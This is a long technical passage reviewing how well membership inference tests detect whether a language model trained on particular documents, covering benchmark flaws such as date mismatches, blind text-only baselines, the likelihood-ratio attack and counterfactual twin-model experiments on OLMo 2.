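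On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the model's training data. For a 200-word article, that is about 63 of its 194 sequences, scattered over other documents. The average was 39.3% for arXiv papers, 41.0% for medical papers, 72.8% for mathematics problems and 76.9% for GitHub. This overlap comes from stock phrases, quotations and standard formats, so removing duplicate documents doesn't get rid of it.

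Duan and colleagues then kept only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less and recalculated the scores. The AUC of the loss score rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.527 to 0.787 on arXiv. On medical papers, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.512 to 0.792.

The filter may have raised the scores by leaving only unusual non-members, so the experiment doesn't establish that overlap had been hiding a strong membership signal. A medical paper that shares few phrases with thousands of others is unusual, and would be harder to predict even for a model that had trained on none of the papers being compared. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter makes the two groups different kinds of text. The reference score, which adjusts for how hard a text is to predict, rose only from 0.559 to 0.595 on the medical papers. This suggests that most of the improvement in the other scores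 came from how unusual the remaining non-members were.

Researchers still give both explanations. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), which proposes a new score, lists limited exposure, redundant data and near-duplicates among the reasons a single document leaves a weak or ambiguous signal.

### A split made by the training order

MIMIR's own training and test sets are not perfectly matched. Wang and colleagues, who built CheckMIABench, trace the problem to how MIMIR handles duplicates. Suppose the Pile contains two near-identical copies of a rare document. If both land in the training portion, deduplication removes one, but if both land in the test portion, both remain, because MIMIR compares test documents only with the training data. The two portions therefore contain different mixtures of documents, even though the original split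 was random. In some versions of the benchmark, a classifier using only the documents' words, and no information from the model, could separate training documents from test documents with an AUC of up to 0.86.

Ideally, researchers would remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, but they cannot do that for a model that already exists. CheckMIABench instead splits the data at a point in the random training order, with members before it and non-members after it. EleutherAI shuffled the data only after preparing it and packing it into pieces of equal length, so both groups had gone through the same collection, cleaning and removal of duplicates.

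Wang and colleagues used the Pythia models saved at step 97,000, with text from the next 1,500 training steps as non-members. They also used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at step 400,000. As a check, they trained several kinds of classifier to separate members from non-members using the text alone. The best AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, so the classifiers detected no difference in the text that could distort a membership score.

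Six scores, each run on five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. On the OLMo model, five scores gave AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521. None of these results was statistically distinguishable from guessing. At an FPR of 1%, one score identified 2.5% of the members on the smallest Pythia model, but only 0.6% on the largest.

This comparison is the best controlled, but it could miss a small effect. Each AUC came from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and had a standard error of about 0.013, so a true value of 0.52 would be hard to tell from 0.5. Wang and colleagues also left out the simple reference score, which had done best in MIMIR. Their results therefore don't contradict the slightly higher figures that Duan and colleagues reported. The test used packed pieces, which can contain the end of one document and the start of another, so the result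 may not apply exactly to whole documents.

### Eighteen methods on OLMo 2

The broadest comparison so far is OLMo-Detect, from October 2026. Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using nine kinds of text from all three stages of training.

They matched the members and non-members instead of splitting the documents at random. Where the developers had kept only documents above some quality threshold, the non-members came from just below it and the members from just above it. A search program then picked a set of members whose word frequencies, total length and, where known, dates resembled those of the non-members. A classifier given only the words scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text.

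Two methods tied for the best AUC, 0.68 averaged over all models and stages. They were the zlib score, which dates from 2020, and a classifier trained on labelled members and non-members of the same kind of text. An author would rarely have such examples, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers trained it on other kinds of text. The plain loss reached 0.65 and Min-K% Prob 0.66. Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on Min-K% Prob, reached only 0.56.

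The tests worked better on larger models, but the improvement slowed above 13 billion parameters. The average for the 15 methods that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The zlib score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 and then to 0.72. These results give no strong reason to expect the tests to work much better on bigger commercial models, though a levelling-off between two models is weak evidence about systems many times larger.

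The average of 0.68 overstates what an author can expect. Shi, Xiang and colleagues weight each stage equally, and each kind of text equally within its stage, so three sets of curated mathematics make up more than a quarter of the average. On text from the first stage, which includes web pages, academic papers and code, the zlib score reached only 0.59 and the best method 0.61.

Even those figures are higher than the ones from CheckMIABench. The documents in OLMo-Detect are much longer than MIMIR's 200 words (the web pages average about 1,400 tokens), so each score is based on more evidence. Repetition may also raise the figures. The member web pages each appeared about nine times in the training data, while the researchers had rejected any non-member that shared many phrases with that data. A check on word frequencies might not catch every difference this creates. Some of the groups are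 also small. With 150 member and 150 non-member web pages, a single AUC has a standard error of more than 0.03, so small differences between kinds of text could easily be due to chance.

### Why code and mathematics stood out

GitHub was the only source in MIMIR on which the scores worked well, with an AUC of up to 0.717 on one of the models. Duan and colleagues suspect that their own filter caused this. It removed any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. That affects little ordinary prose, but it removed many typical code files, which are full of copyright notices, standard function definitions and web-page tags. The remaining non-members included more oddities, such as a Burmese news text from a collection of language resources. Such a text is hard for a model to predict, so a test correctly labels it a non-member, but because the text is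 unusual rather than because it was absent from the training data.

Two other results support this account and suggest that code isn't unusually easy to detect. The reference score, which should cancel out difficulty, reached only 0.559 on GitHub for the largest model, no better than on most other sources. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched members and non-members in code, the more effective methods averaged 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java, close to their average of 0.62 on web pages.

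The mathematics result is harder to dismiss. GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems that developers use both to train models and to test them. The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.88 on its problems, 0.90 on a version with worked solutions, and 0.74 on a third set of harder problems with solutions. Across all other kinds of text, they averaged 0.59. In separating GSM8K members from non-members, the zlib score had an AUC of 0.99 on the largest OLMo 2 model and 1.00 on the OLMo 3 model of the same size.

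Mathematical content alone doesn't explain this. Mathematics pages from the web averaged 0.57 and questions from a mathematics forum 0.61, and the mathematics problems in the Pile had given AUCs around 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the curated problems appeared more often in the training data. The forum questions and the GSM8K problems both appeared about six times, yet only the GSM8K problems were easy to detect. The harder problems with solutions appeared only 1.5 times on average.

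Counting exact copies may understate how often OLMo 2 trained on GSM8K problems, because they appeared in one form in its second training stage and in another in its third. The format of the problems may also make training on them easier to detect. They are short and closely resemble one another, so their losses probably vary less than those of web pages, and a small drop caused by training would stand out more. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not vary the format separately.

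The same uniformity made ReCaLL fail badly on GSM8K. ReCaLL places an unseen text in front of the document and measures how much this changes the document's probability, on the assumption that the extra text disrupts members more than non-members. In GSM8K the extra text was another word problem, which served as an example and made members easier to predict. ReCaLL's AUC there was 0.10, so it ranked members below non-members nine times out of ten. Someone who already knows which problems are members can reverse the score, but an accuser relying on the usual direction would have classified most of the training problems as non-members.

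These exceptions matter more to someone checking whether a model trained on a published test's questions than to a novelist or a newspaper. Novels and news articles are closer to web pages and academic papers, and on academic papers the more effective methods averaged 0.50.

### A missing trace or a score that misses it

An AUC near 0.5 shows that one particular score comes out about the same for members and non-members, but training may still have changed the model. Another calculation from the same probabilities might separate the two groups, and adding more documents to the benchmark would not show whether one exists. Duan and colleagues say that training at this scale may leave little imprint on the model, or that members and non-members may be too alike to tell apart, but they allow that stronger tests could do better.

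To settle the question, researchers need to measure how much a document's probability changes when the developer adds it to the training data. The scores in these benchmarks are calculated from only the final probability, which depends mostly on how predictable the document was to begin with. When Banaei and colleagues compared their OLMo 2 model with its exact counterfactual, they got an AUC of 0.767 on documents inserted once. Training had therefore left a detectable trace in that model, but scores that used no reference model mostly failed to detect it, staying within 0.07 of chance.

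## How benchmarks made the tests look successful

Min-K% Prob does barely better than guessing on Wikipedia text from the Pile. Yet when Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced it in 2023, they reported an AUC of 0.74 on Wikipedia text for Meta's LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on books for OpenAI's GPT-3. Several research groups have since found that the members and non-members chosen for those tests differed in age.

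Outsiders had no list of either model's training documents, so Shi, Ajith and colleagues inferred membership from dates. In their Wikipedia benchmark, WikiMIA, the members are event pages dated before 2017 and the non-members are event pages dated 2023 or later. Most developers train on Wikipedia, so the same two sets work for almost any model built between those dates. In their book benchmark, BookMIA, the members are books that GPT-3 had demonstrably memorized, and the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later.

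Nearly all of WikiMIA's labels are probably correct. But every member is at least six years older than every non-member, so a score that depends only on a text's age will seem to detect membership.

### Two experiments with swapped pages

Duan and colleagues tested the effect of article age directly. They kept the same Pythia models and again took Wikipedia members from before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. On the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference score, from 0.517 to 0.719 for Min-K% Prob, and from 0.516 to 0.680 for the plain loss. The model was the same in both comparisons, so the rise came from the newer articles.

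These articles also shared less wording with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences appeared in it, compared with 32.5% or 39.3% for the original non-members (the paper gives both figures). In a similar experiment with arXiv papers, the AUC generally rose as the non-members' dates got later.

The reference score rose the most, which is unexpected because text on new subjects should be hard for a second model to predict too. Perhaps the reference model had more recent training data than Pythia, so that the articles from 2023 were hard to predict mainly for Pythia, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

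The difference in age also distorts the threshold. If an arbiter chooses a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of articles from 2023, the test may wrongly flag far more than 1% of unused articles from 2019, because these are likely to be easier for the model to predict. Duan and colleagues warn that a test using such a threshold detects an article's date rather than its membership in the training data.

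The researchers could not reproduce the earlier studies' exact set-up, so they left open whether dates explain all of those results. In their own experiment, the members were training documents, so some of the 0.796 score could still reflect training.

Maini and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation portion, which EleutherAI had kept out of Pythia's training data, and left the newer pages unchanged. Pythia had been trained on neither set, so a real membership test should have had an AUC of about 0.5. Min-K% Prob reached about 0.7, roughly the same as on the original WikiMIA.

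In a real dispute, the same test would tend to indicate that an innocent developer had trained on the suspect texts whenever those texts were older than the comparison texts. The score did correctly reflect that the model knew less about 2023 than about earlier years. Maini and colleagues conclude that such tests detect whether a model's training covered a concept, not whether it included a particular sentence.

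### Classifiers that ignore the model

If the documents differ this much, a classifier should be able to separate them without using the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, with three simple kinds of classifier that use only the text.

The date classifier extracts every date in a text and classifies the text as a member if all of them fall before a cutoff. It misclassifies new pages that mention only old dates. Even so, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The best published test, Min-K%++, had identified 43.2%.

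The word classifier learns which words are typical of members and non-members, regardless of their order. Any two sets of texts differ in some words by chance, so Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the documents and tested it on the other 20%. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members.

The phrase classifier is designed to identify members confidently at a low false positive rate. It lists every sequence of one to five words and selects phrases one at a time, starting with the most characteristic of members. It labels a new text a member if the text contains any of the selected phrases.

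On all eight benchmarks they tried, one of these blind baselines scored higher than the best published test with access to a model:

| Benchmark | Members / non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Event pages before 2017 / from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorized / books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
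| Temporal Wiki | Articles before March 2020 / from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers before March 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
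| LAION-MI | Image captions in English / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books put online before February 2019 / after | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The margin is tiny on three of these benchmarks. For the Gutenberg books and the last two arXiv sets, Das and colleagues had to rebuild the benchmarks because the originals were not public. The comparison is also uneven, since the word and phrase classifiers learn from labelled examples and many of the published tests do not. The table therefore does not show that a blind classifier is always the better tool. But the text alone was enough to reach these scores, so they are not evidence that the tests detected anything about training.

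Part of the published BookMIA result may be genuine. The word classifier succeeded partly by recognizing particular books and authors, for instance by their characters' names. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the 0.880 of Min-K% Prob. A genuine signal is also more likely for books that GPT-3 had memorized than for a typical book. But subtracting one AUC from the other does not give the size of the genuine part.

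### How many evaluations were affected

In the same week, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of 22 studies. ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' name for such surveys.) They found that the inventors of at least ten new tests had evaluated them on members and non-members collected after the model's release, using either WikiMIA and BookMIA or similarly built sets.

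They then trained their own word classifier on all six datasets of this kind that they could obtain. It separated members from non-members in every one. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, and about 0.6 on a set of arXiv abstracts and on StackMIAsub, a set of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On WikiMIA the most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. The arXiv abstracts rarely mention dates, but newer ones use words such as "training" and "github" more often.

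Two of the six datasets came from an earlier study by Meeus. He had tried to prevent the problem in the Gutenberg set by choosing only books first published between 1850 and 1910 for both groups. But the books had gone online at different times, and Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to each file. For example, web links that used to end in ".htm" later ended in ".html". Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the word classifier's AUC only from 0.997 to 0.889. The books that went online later contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

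A flawed benchmark also makes it impossible to say which test is best. The inventors of several newer tests had reported improvements over older ones, but when Meeus and colleagues ran the newer tests on MIMIR, leaving out GitHub, the AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539. The survey also lists studies whose conclusions are doubtful because they used the flawed datasets to check whether watermarks protect training data or whether a model had "unlearned" a text.

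Meeus and colleagues recommend four benchmarks for future tests:

- Short excerpts from MIMIR in its mildly filtered version, without GitHub.
- Whole arXiv papers from the training and test portions of the Pile.
- Random sequences that researchers planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.
- arXiv papers from just before and just after the cutoff date of OpenLLaMA.

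Das and colleagues add the models from DataComp-LM, a project that drew its training data at random from a much larger pool of web text. Researchers can use the rest of the pool as non-members, as long as they apply the same quality filter that the developers applied to the training data.

### Shifts that hide a signal

A mismatch between members and non-members can also make a test look worse than it is. Shi, Xiang and colleagues showed this with a "shifted" variant of OLMo-Detect that covers seven of the original's nine kinds of text. They kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with random ones from the same part of the training data. The new members still matched the non-members in number and total length, but no longer in quality, date or vocabulary.

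They compared 14 methods on the two versions, averaging over the four model sizes. For every method, the AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text. Each method's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.42. On mathematics pages from the web, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib score fell by 0.31, although both scores use the same probabilities from the same models.

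Subtracting a fixed amount from every result therefore cannot correct for a shift. Comparisons with later documents usually make a test look better than it is, because new events are hard to predict, but a difference in quality or length can raise one score and lower another. An accuser who tried several scores on badly matched documents would have a good chance of finding one that supported her case.

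### Attempts to repair the comparison

Comparing arXiv papers from February and March 2023 removes most of the difference in age between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues borrowed the idea from economists, who compare people just above and just below an income limit to measure the effect of a benefit. Their word classifier had an AUC of 0.534 here (standard deviation 0.027), compared with 0.690 when the members came from all years. Published membership tests also did little better than chance on these papers.

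Even papers written a month apart differ in some ways. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting code for a conference with a March deadline. Words such as "speaker-dependent" were more typical of February. By looking for such words, the phrase classifier identified 2.7% of the February papers at an FPR of 1%, which is a small share but slightly more than the 2.5% for the best test with access to the model. Two sets can be almost identical on average and still differ in a few unusual documents, and the results of a test with a strict threshold depend on those documents.

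LAION-MI, a benchmark for image-generating models, has the same weakness. Its makers translated foreign captions into English to serve as non-members, then selected documents so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But the members' captions occasionally contained odd characters that the translation program did not produce. Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of the members at a false positive rate of 1% by searching for short sequences of characters.

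Other researchers have tried to remove the bias more thoroughly. Meeus and colleagues describe two methods by Eichler and colleagues, one that selects documents until both sets contain similar phrases and one that selects them until a blind classifier fails. Meeus and colleagues accept that this removes the known differences, but think it is hard to be sure that no others remain and that the selection hasn't created new ones. A classifier's failure is also no longer an independent check if researchers selected the documents to make it fail. The same concern applies to some extent to OLMo-Detect, whose makers matched word frequencies and then checked the result with a word classifier.

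Filtering a benchmark can make its members and non-members easier to tell apart. Meeus and colleagues ran their word classifier on the strictly filtered version of MIMIR, where the membership scores had risen sharply. The classifier, which does not use the model, reached an AUC of 0.783 on medical papers, compared with 0.792 for Min-K% Prob, and 0.730 on arXiv papers, compared with 0.787 for the plain loss. Most of the rise could therefore have come from which documents the filter selected.

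Another suggestion is to keep an imperfect benchmark and require a test to beat the blind baseline. That could work where the baseline is weak. On WikiMIA, the baseline is nearly perfect, so a test has almost no room to beat it and may fail to do so even if it detects some real effect of training. Splitting the data at random, as Wang and colleagues did by using Pythia's training order, is the cleaner solution.

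### WikiMIA in 2026

Researchers still report results on WikiMIA. In September 2026, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* proposed a score that compares the model's loss on each token with its uncertainty about that token. The paper's main tables cover WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, and the MIMIR results are in an appendix for lack of space.

The new score had an average AUC of 0.696 on WikiMIA and 0.628 on StackMIAsub. The best older test had 0.679 on WikiMIA. The word classifier of Meeus and colleagues had reached 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.612 on StackMIAsub without using the language model, so a gain of 0.017 on WikiMIA is not evidence that the new score detects membership better. It may still be an improvement, and the paper also includes a better-controlled experiment, in which further training on selected texts lowered their scores.

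One paper does not show how common the practice is, but date-based benchmarks have continued to appear. Four of the eight earlier benchmarks that Shi, Xiang and colleagues list separate members from non-members by date. One of the four, WikiMIA-24, was introduced in 2025. Like WikiMIA, it takes its members from before 2017, but its non-members come from a year later than WikiMIA's, which widens the gap between the two groups.

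### What a blind baseline can miss

An arbiter can run the same check in a real dispute by training a blind classifier to distinguish the author's suspect set from the held-out set before computing any membership scores. If the classifier succeeds, a difference in membership scores may have nothing to do with training, so the comparison cannot support an accusation as it stands. If the classifier fails, that alone does not make the comparison valid.

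A word classifier can only put a lower limit on how much two sets differ, because a better classifier might find differences it misses. It may also fail to detect a difference because there are too few documents. With 100 texts on each side, its AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a true value of 0.57 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5.

The disputed language model also captures much that a word classifier does not, including grammar, word order and facts about the world. A page about an event in 2023 may be hard to predict for a model whose training data ends in 2020, even if the page contains no dates and only common words. A membership score could therefore separate old pages from new ones better than any blind classifier, even if the developer had trained the model on none of them.

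## Experiments that train a model with and without the text

Most benchmarks test one model on different texts, so a difference between the texts can be mistaken for evidence of membership. Researchers who train their own models can instead hold the text fixed and compare models that were trained on it with models that were not. An outsider cannot do this with a closed commercial model, but the experiments show how strong the evidence is under nearly ideal conditions.

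### The likelihood-ratio attack

The best-known test of this kind is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. To test for a document $x$, the tester goes through five steps:

1. Gather a large pool of documents that includes $x$.
2. Train many reference models in the same way as the disputed model, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on $x$.
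3. Compute each reference model's loss on $x$, keeping the models trained with $x$ apart from those trained without it.
4. Fit a bell curve (a normal distribution) to each of the two groups of losses.
5. Compute the disputed model's loss on $x$, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{with}}\big(\mathcal{L}(x;M)\big)}{p_{\text{without}}\big(\mathcal{L}(x;M)\big)}$$

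Suppose the models trained without a chapter have an average loss of 2.50 on it, and the models trained with it 2.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the disputed model's loss is 2.42, that loss is about three times as likely from a model that trained on the chapter as from one that didn't. For an easier chapter, the averages might be 2.40 and 2.35. The same loss would then be only about 0.4 times as likely from a model that trained on the chapter, which is evidence against membership. A test that used the same loss threshold for every text would give both chapters the same result.

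Carlini and colleagues saw this variation when they trained 1,024 image classifiers, each on a random half of the same dataset. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never trained on them, while others still had a fairly high loss after a model had trained on them.

LiRA uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with the same false positive rate (FPR), the one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most members. LiRA only approximates that ideal test, because it uses the loss instead of the whole model and assumes the losses follow bell curves.

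An "offline" version takes less compute because it trains only models without $x$. It calculates how often such a model would do as well on $x$ as the disputed model does. This is close to the error rate needed to prove training, since the text stays fixed while the model varies.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members for an image classifier, while the plain loss identified none. The gain was much smaller on text. When Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half a million sentences, LiRA identified 1.4% of them, compared with 0.1% for the loss.

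### Four thousand models

LiRA requires a full training run for every reference model, so for years nobody tried it on language models trained at realistic scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. Their largest experiment drew on a pool of 100 million documents.

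Each test used 128 reference models, about 64 trained with the document and 64 without. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.594 with four reference models of each kind and 0.678 with 64 of each. Doubling the number again barely raised the AUC, so a shortage of reference models does not explain the results that follow.

Under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The lowest was 0.547, for 489 million, and the largest model, with just over a billion, had 0.553. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same AUC at every size, because they increased the training data in proportion to model size, and they did not find a firm explanation for the drops. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, membership inference consistently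 worked better on larger models.

Commercial developers generally use far more text per parameter. Even the small OLMo 2 model had about 4,000 tokens per parameter, 200 times as many as these models. More data probably makes detection harder, though the experiment only partly supports this. For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and was below 0.7 with 50,000 or ten million.

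Membership inference worked better overall when a model trained on the same data twice. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset and another of the same size twice on half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 after the single pass and 0.744 after two passes over the half. But the gain came at high false positive rates, and at the low rates needed to support an accusation, the second pass did not clearly increase the share of members identified.

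LiRA's decisions about individual documents were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that for many training documents, the decision was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, and it could change with the random order of the training data or the particular model under test. This is a milder, real example of the problem that Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrated with their invented, extreme "bad" model, in which a score depends on the random details of one training run.

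LiRA was often wrong even about the documents it scored highest. Of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Picking documents at random would have found about 500, because half of the pool had been used for training.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the model could reproduce these 1,000 documents. They supplied the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the next 50. The highest probability for any member was about 0.7%, and for most documents it was around $10^{-44}$ or smaller. They found no correlation between a high LiRA score and the ease of extracting the text, but this small model could reproduce almost nothing after one pass, so the experiment had little chance of finding one. It does establish that training on a text can leave a detectable trace in a model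 that can't reproduce the text.

### A twin for a released model

Hayes and colleagues trained small models from scratch. Banaei and colleagues instead altered the training of a released model, in the OLMo 2 experiment mentioned earlier.

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion tokens, then on a further 50 billion tokens of selected text in a stage called mid-training. During this stage the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls steadily to zero. The institute published the model from just before mid-training, the data, and the random seed that fixes the data's order. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat the stage with the same text in the same positions, except where they substituted their own documents. They used the institute's finished model, which had not trained on those documents, for comparison.

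The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the training stage began. A coin flip decided which one went into training. The substituted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens in the stage.

The main results cover 4,832 of these pairs, in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document had been in the earlier training data. To check the second condition, the researchers searched all 8.3 terabytes of that data for shared passages of 40 words or more, but the search could have missed shorter overlaps and close paraphrases.

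For each document $d$, they measured how much lower its loss was in the altered model than in the twin:

$$\tau(d)=\mathcal{L}(d;M_{\text{twin}})-\mathcal{L}(d;M_{\text{altered}})$$

This gain is the reference score from the first section with its sign reversed, so a high value indicates membership. The effect of training on a document is its gain minus its partner's gain. The average effect given earlier, 0.0221 per token, means that a single exposure made each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs, too many to be plausibly due to chance.

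When testing a single document, however, the tester has no partner document that got the opposite result in the coin flip. She has only the document's gain and a threshold. Used this way, the gain had the AUC of 0.767 and the true positive rate (TPR) of 3.8% at 1% FPR already reported. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 0.19%, only 0.09 percentage points better than guessing.

The overall effect is clear, but verdicts on individual documents are poor, because training shifted nearly every member's score slightly and left no distinct group of high-scoring members. Scores also rose for documents that the altered model had never seen, by an average of 0.0243. This was slightly more than the effect of membership, and the gains varied widely between documents. Training on similar documents probably caused most of this rise, though the two runs also used different hardware settings.

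A standardised score raised the TPR at 1% FPR to 8.8%. It divides a document's gain by the standard error of the differences between its tokens, so a small gain spread steadily over a long document counts for more than the same gain produced by a few tokens. The researchers had specified only the plain gain before the experiment and added this score afterwards. It has no setting that they could have tuned to the data, but it still needs confirmation on another model.

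### How often a positive verdict is right

As in the earlier example of an investigator screening 1,000 documents, the worth of a positive verdict depends on how many of the candidates are members to begin with. If $\pi$ is that share, the proportion of positive verdicts that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The plain gain has a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are members, the test flags 19 members and five non-members, so about 79% of the positives are correct. If only 100 are members, it flags about four members and nine non-members, so about 30% are correct. In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, the TPR divided by the FPR.

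The same calculation for the better versions of the test gives these figures, all at an FPR of 1%:

| Share of candidates that are members | Plain gain (TPR 3.8%) | Standardised score (TPR 8.8%) | Standardised score, a threshold for each source (TPR 31.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 90% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 49% | 78% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% | 62% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

A court would have to decide which row applies before interpreting a positive test result. An author with independent reason to think that the developer copied a whole library containing her book might argue for the top row. An investigator who tests everything in an archive, with no particular suspicion, is much nearer the bottom row.

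Banaei and colleagues also tried to list members with no more than about 5% of the entries wrong. They mixed members and non-members in various proportions and applied a standard statistical procedure for limiting false discoveries. With a single threshold, the plain gain identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members. The standardised score identified 54 of the 4,832 members when half of the candidates were members, about two when a fifth were, and practically none when 5% or fewer were.

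### Short posts and long papers

The last column of the table depends on setting a separate threshold for each kind of source. With a single threshold, documents from other sources had to exceed a value set by the research papers, because unseen papers gained far more than other unseen documents. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421 on average, compared with 0.0066 for unseen StackExchange posts.

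With separate thresholds, the plain gain identified 16.5% of the members at 1% FPR, averaged over the sources. It identified 52.0% of the StackExchange posts, 8.5% and 12.7% of two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. Training had raised the probabilities of posts and papers by about the same amount, but the posts, which are short and often formulaic, varied less from one to the next, so a small gain was easier to detect. This agrees with the earlier guess about school mathematics problems, which are also short and alike.

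These figures are less certain than the pooled ones because each threshold depends on only a few non-members. With 1,000 unseen posts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for an FPR of 1%. The tester also needs enough non-members from the right source, which for a novelist might mean hundreds of comparable novels that the developer certainly did not use.

A longer text helps but does not solve the problem. For arXiv papers, scoring the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, and scoring the first 4,096 gave 0.726. Scoring the rest of each paper added 0.003. By that point, most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between papers, which more tokens from the same paper cannot average out.

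The result also depends on which copy of the text the tester uses. In a side experiment, Banaei and colleagues trained the model on arXiv papers in their original typesetting code, then scored both that code and text extracted from PDF files. The effect was about a third as large on the PDF text, with a wide margin of error. An author who tests a clean manuscript when the developer used a badly converted e-book may lose much of an already faint signal.

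### Thirteen pairs

Differences between documents average out when the tester has many documents. Banaei and colleagues estimated that 13 pairs would be enough for the test to detect training on a collection in 80% of cases where it had occurred, while wrongly reporting it in 5% of cases where it had not. They confirmed the estimate by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their results, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With standardised scores, seven pairs were enough.

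The result does not depend on keeping the pairs together. When the researchers drew members and non-members separately and compared their average gains, the AUC rose from 0.767 with one document in each group to 0.949 with ten and 0.990 with twenty. The next section explains how such averages strengthen a weak signal.

An accuser would want a stricter standard than the 5% level. By the same approximation, about 31 pairs would give 80% power at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Many authors and most newspapers have published far more documents than that.

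But an author cannot recreate the design behind the 13 pairs once the model has been trained. For each suspect document, she would need another of the same kind, length and difficulty that the developer certainly left out, and chance alone must have decided which of the two was included. If the paired documents differ systematically, adding more of them only makes a wrong result look more certain. Banaei and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. The model had trained on neither, but the test classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

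### How good the reference has to be

No outsider would have the twin, an ideal reference, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the tests with two weaker ones. One was another official run of the same stage, which used the same data in a different order. The other was the published model from before that stage.

| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, plain gain | TPR at 1% FPR, standardised score | Pairs for 80% power |
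|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 13 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 14 |
| Published model from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 87 |

The second row confirms that the order of the data hardly matters. But that run used the official data mixture, which an accuser would have to reconstruct from whatever the developer had disclosed, so she could at best match its results. The published earlier model is easier to get, where a developer releases one, but a single verdict based on it is almost worthless, and using it multiplies the number of pairs by nearly seven.

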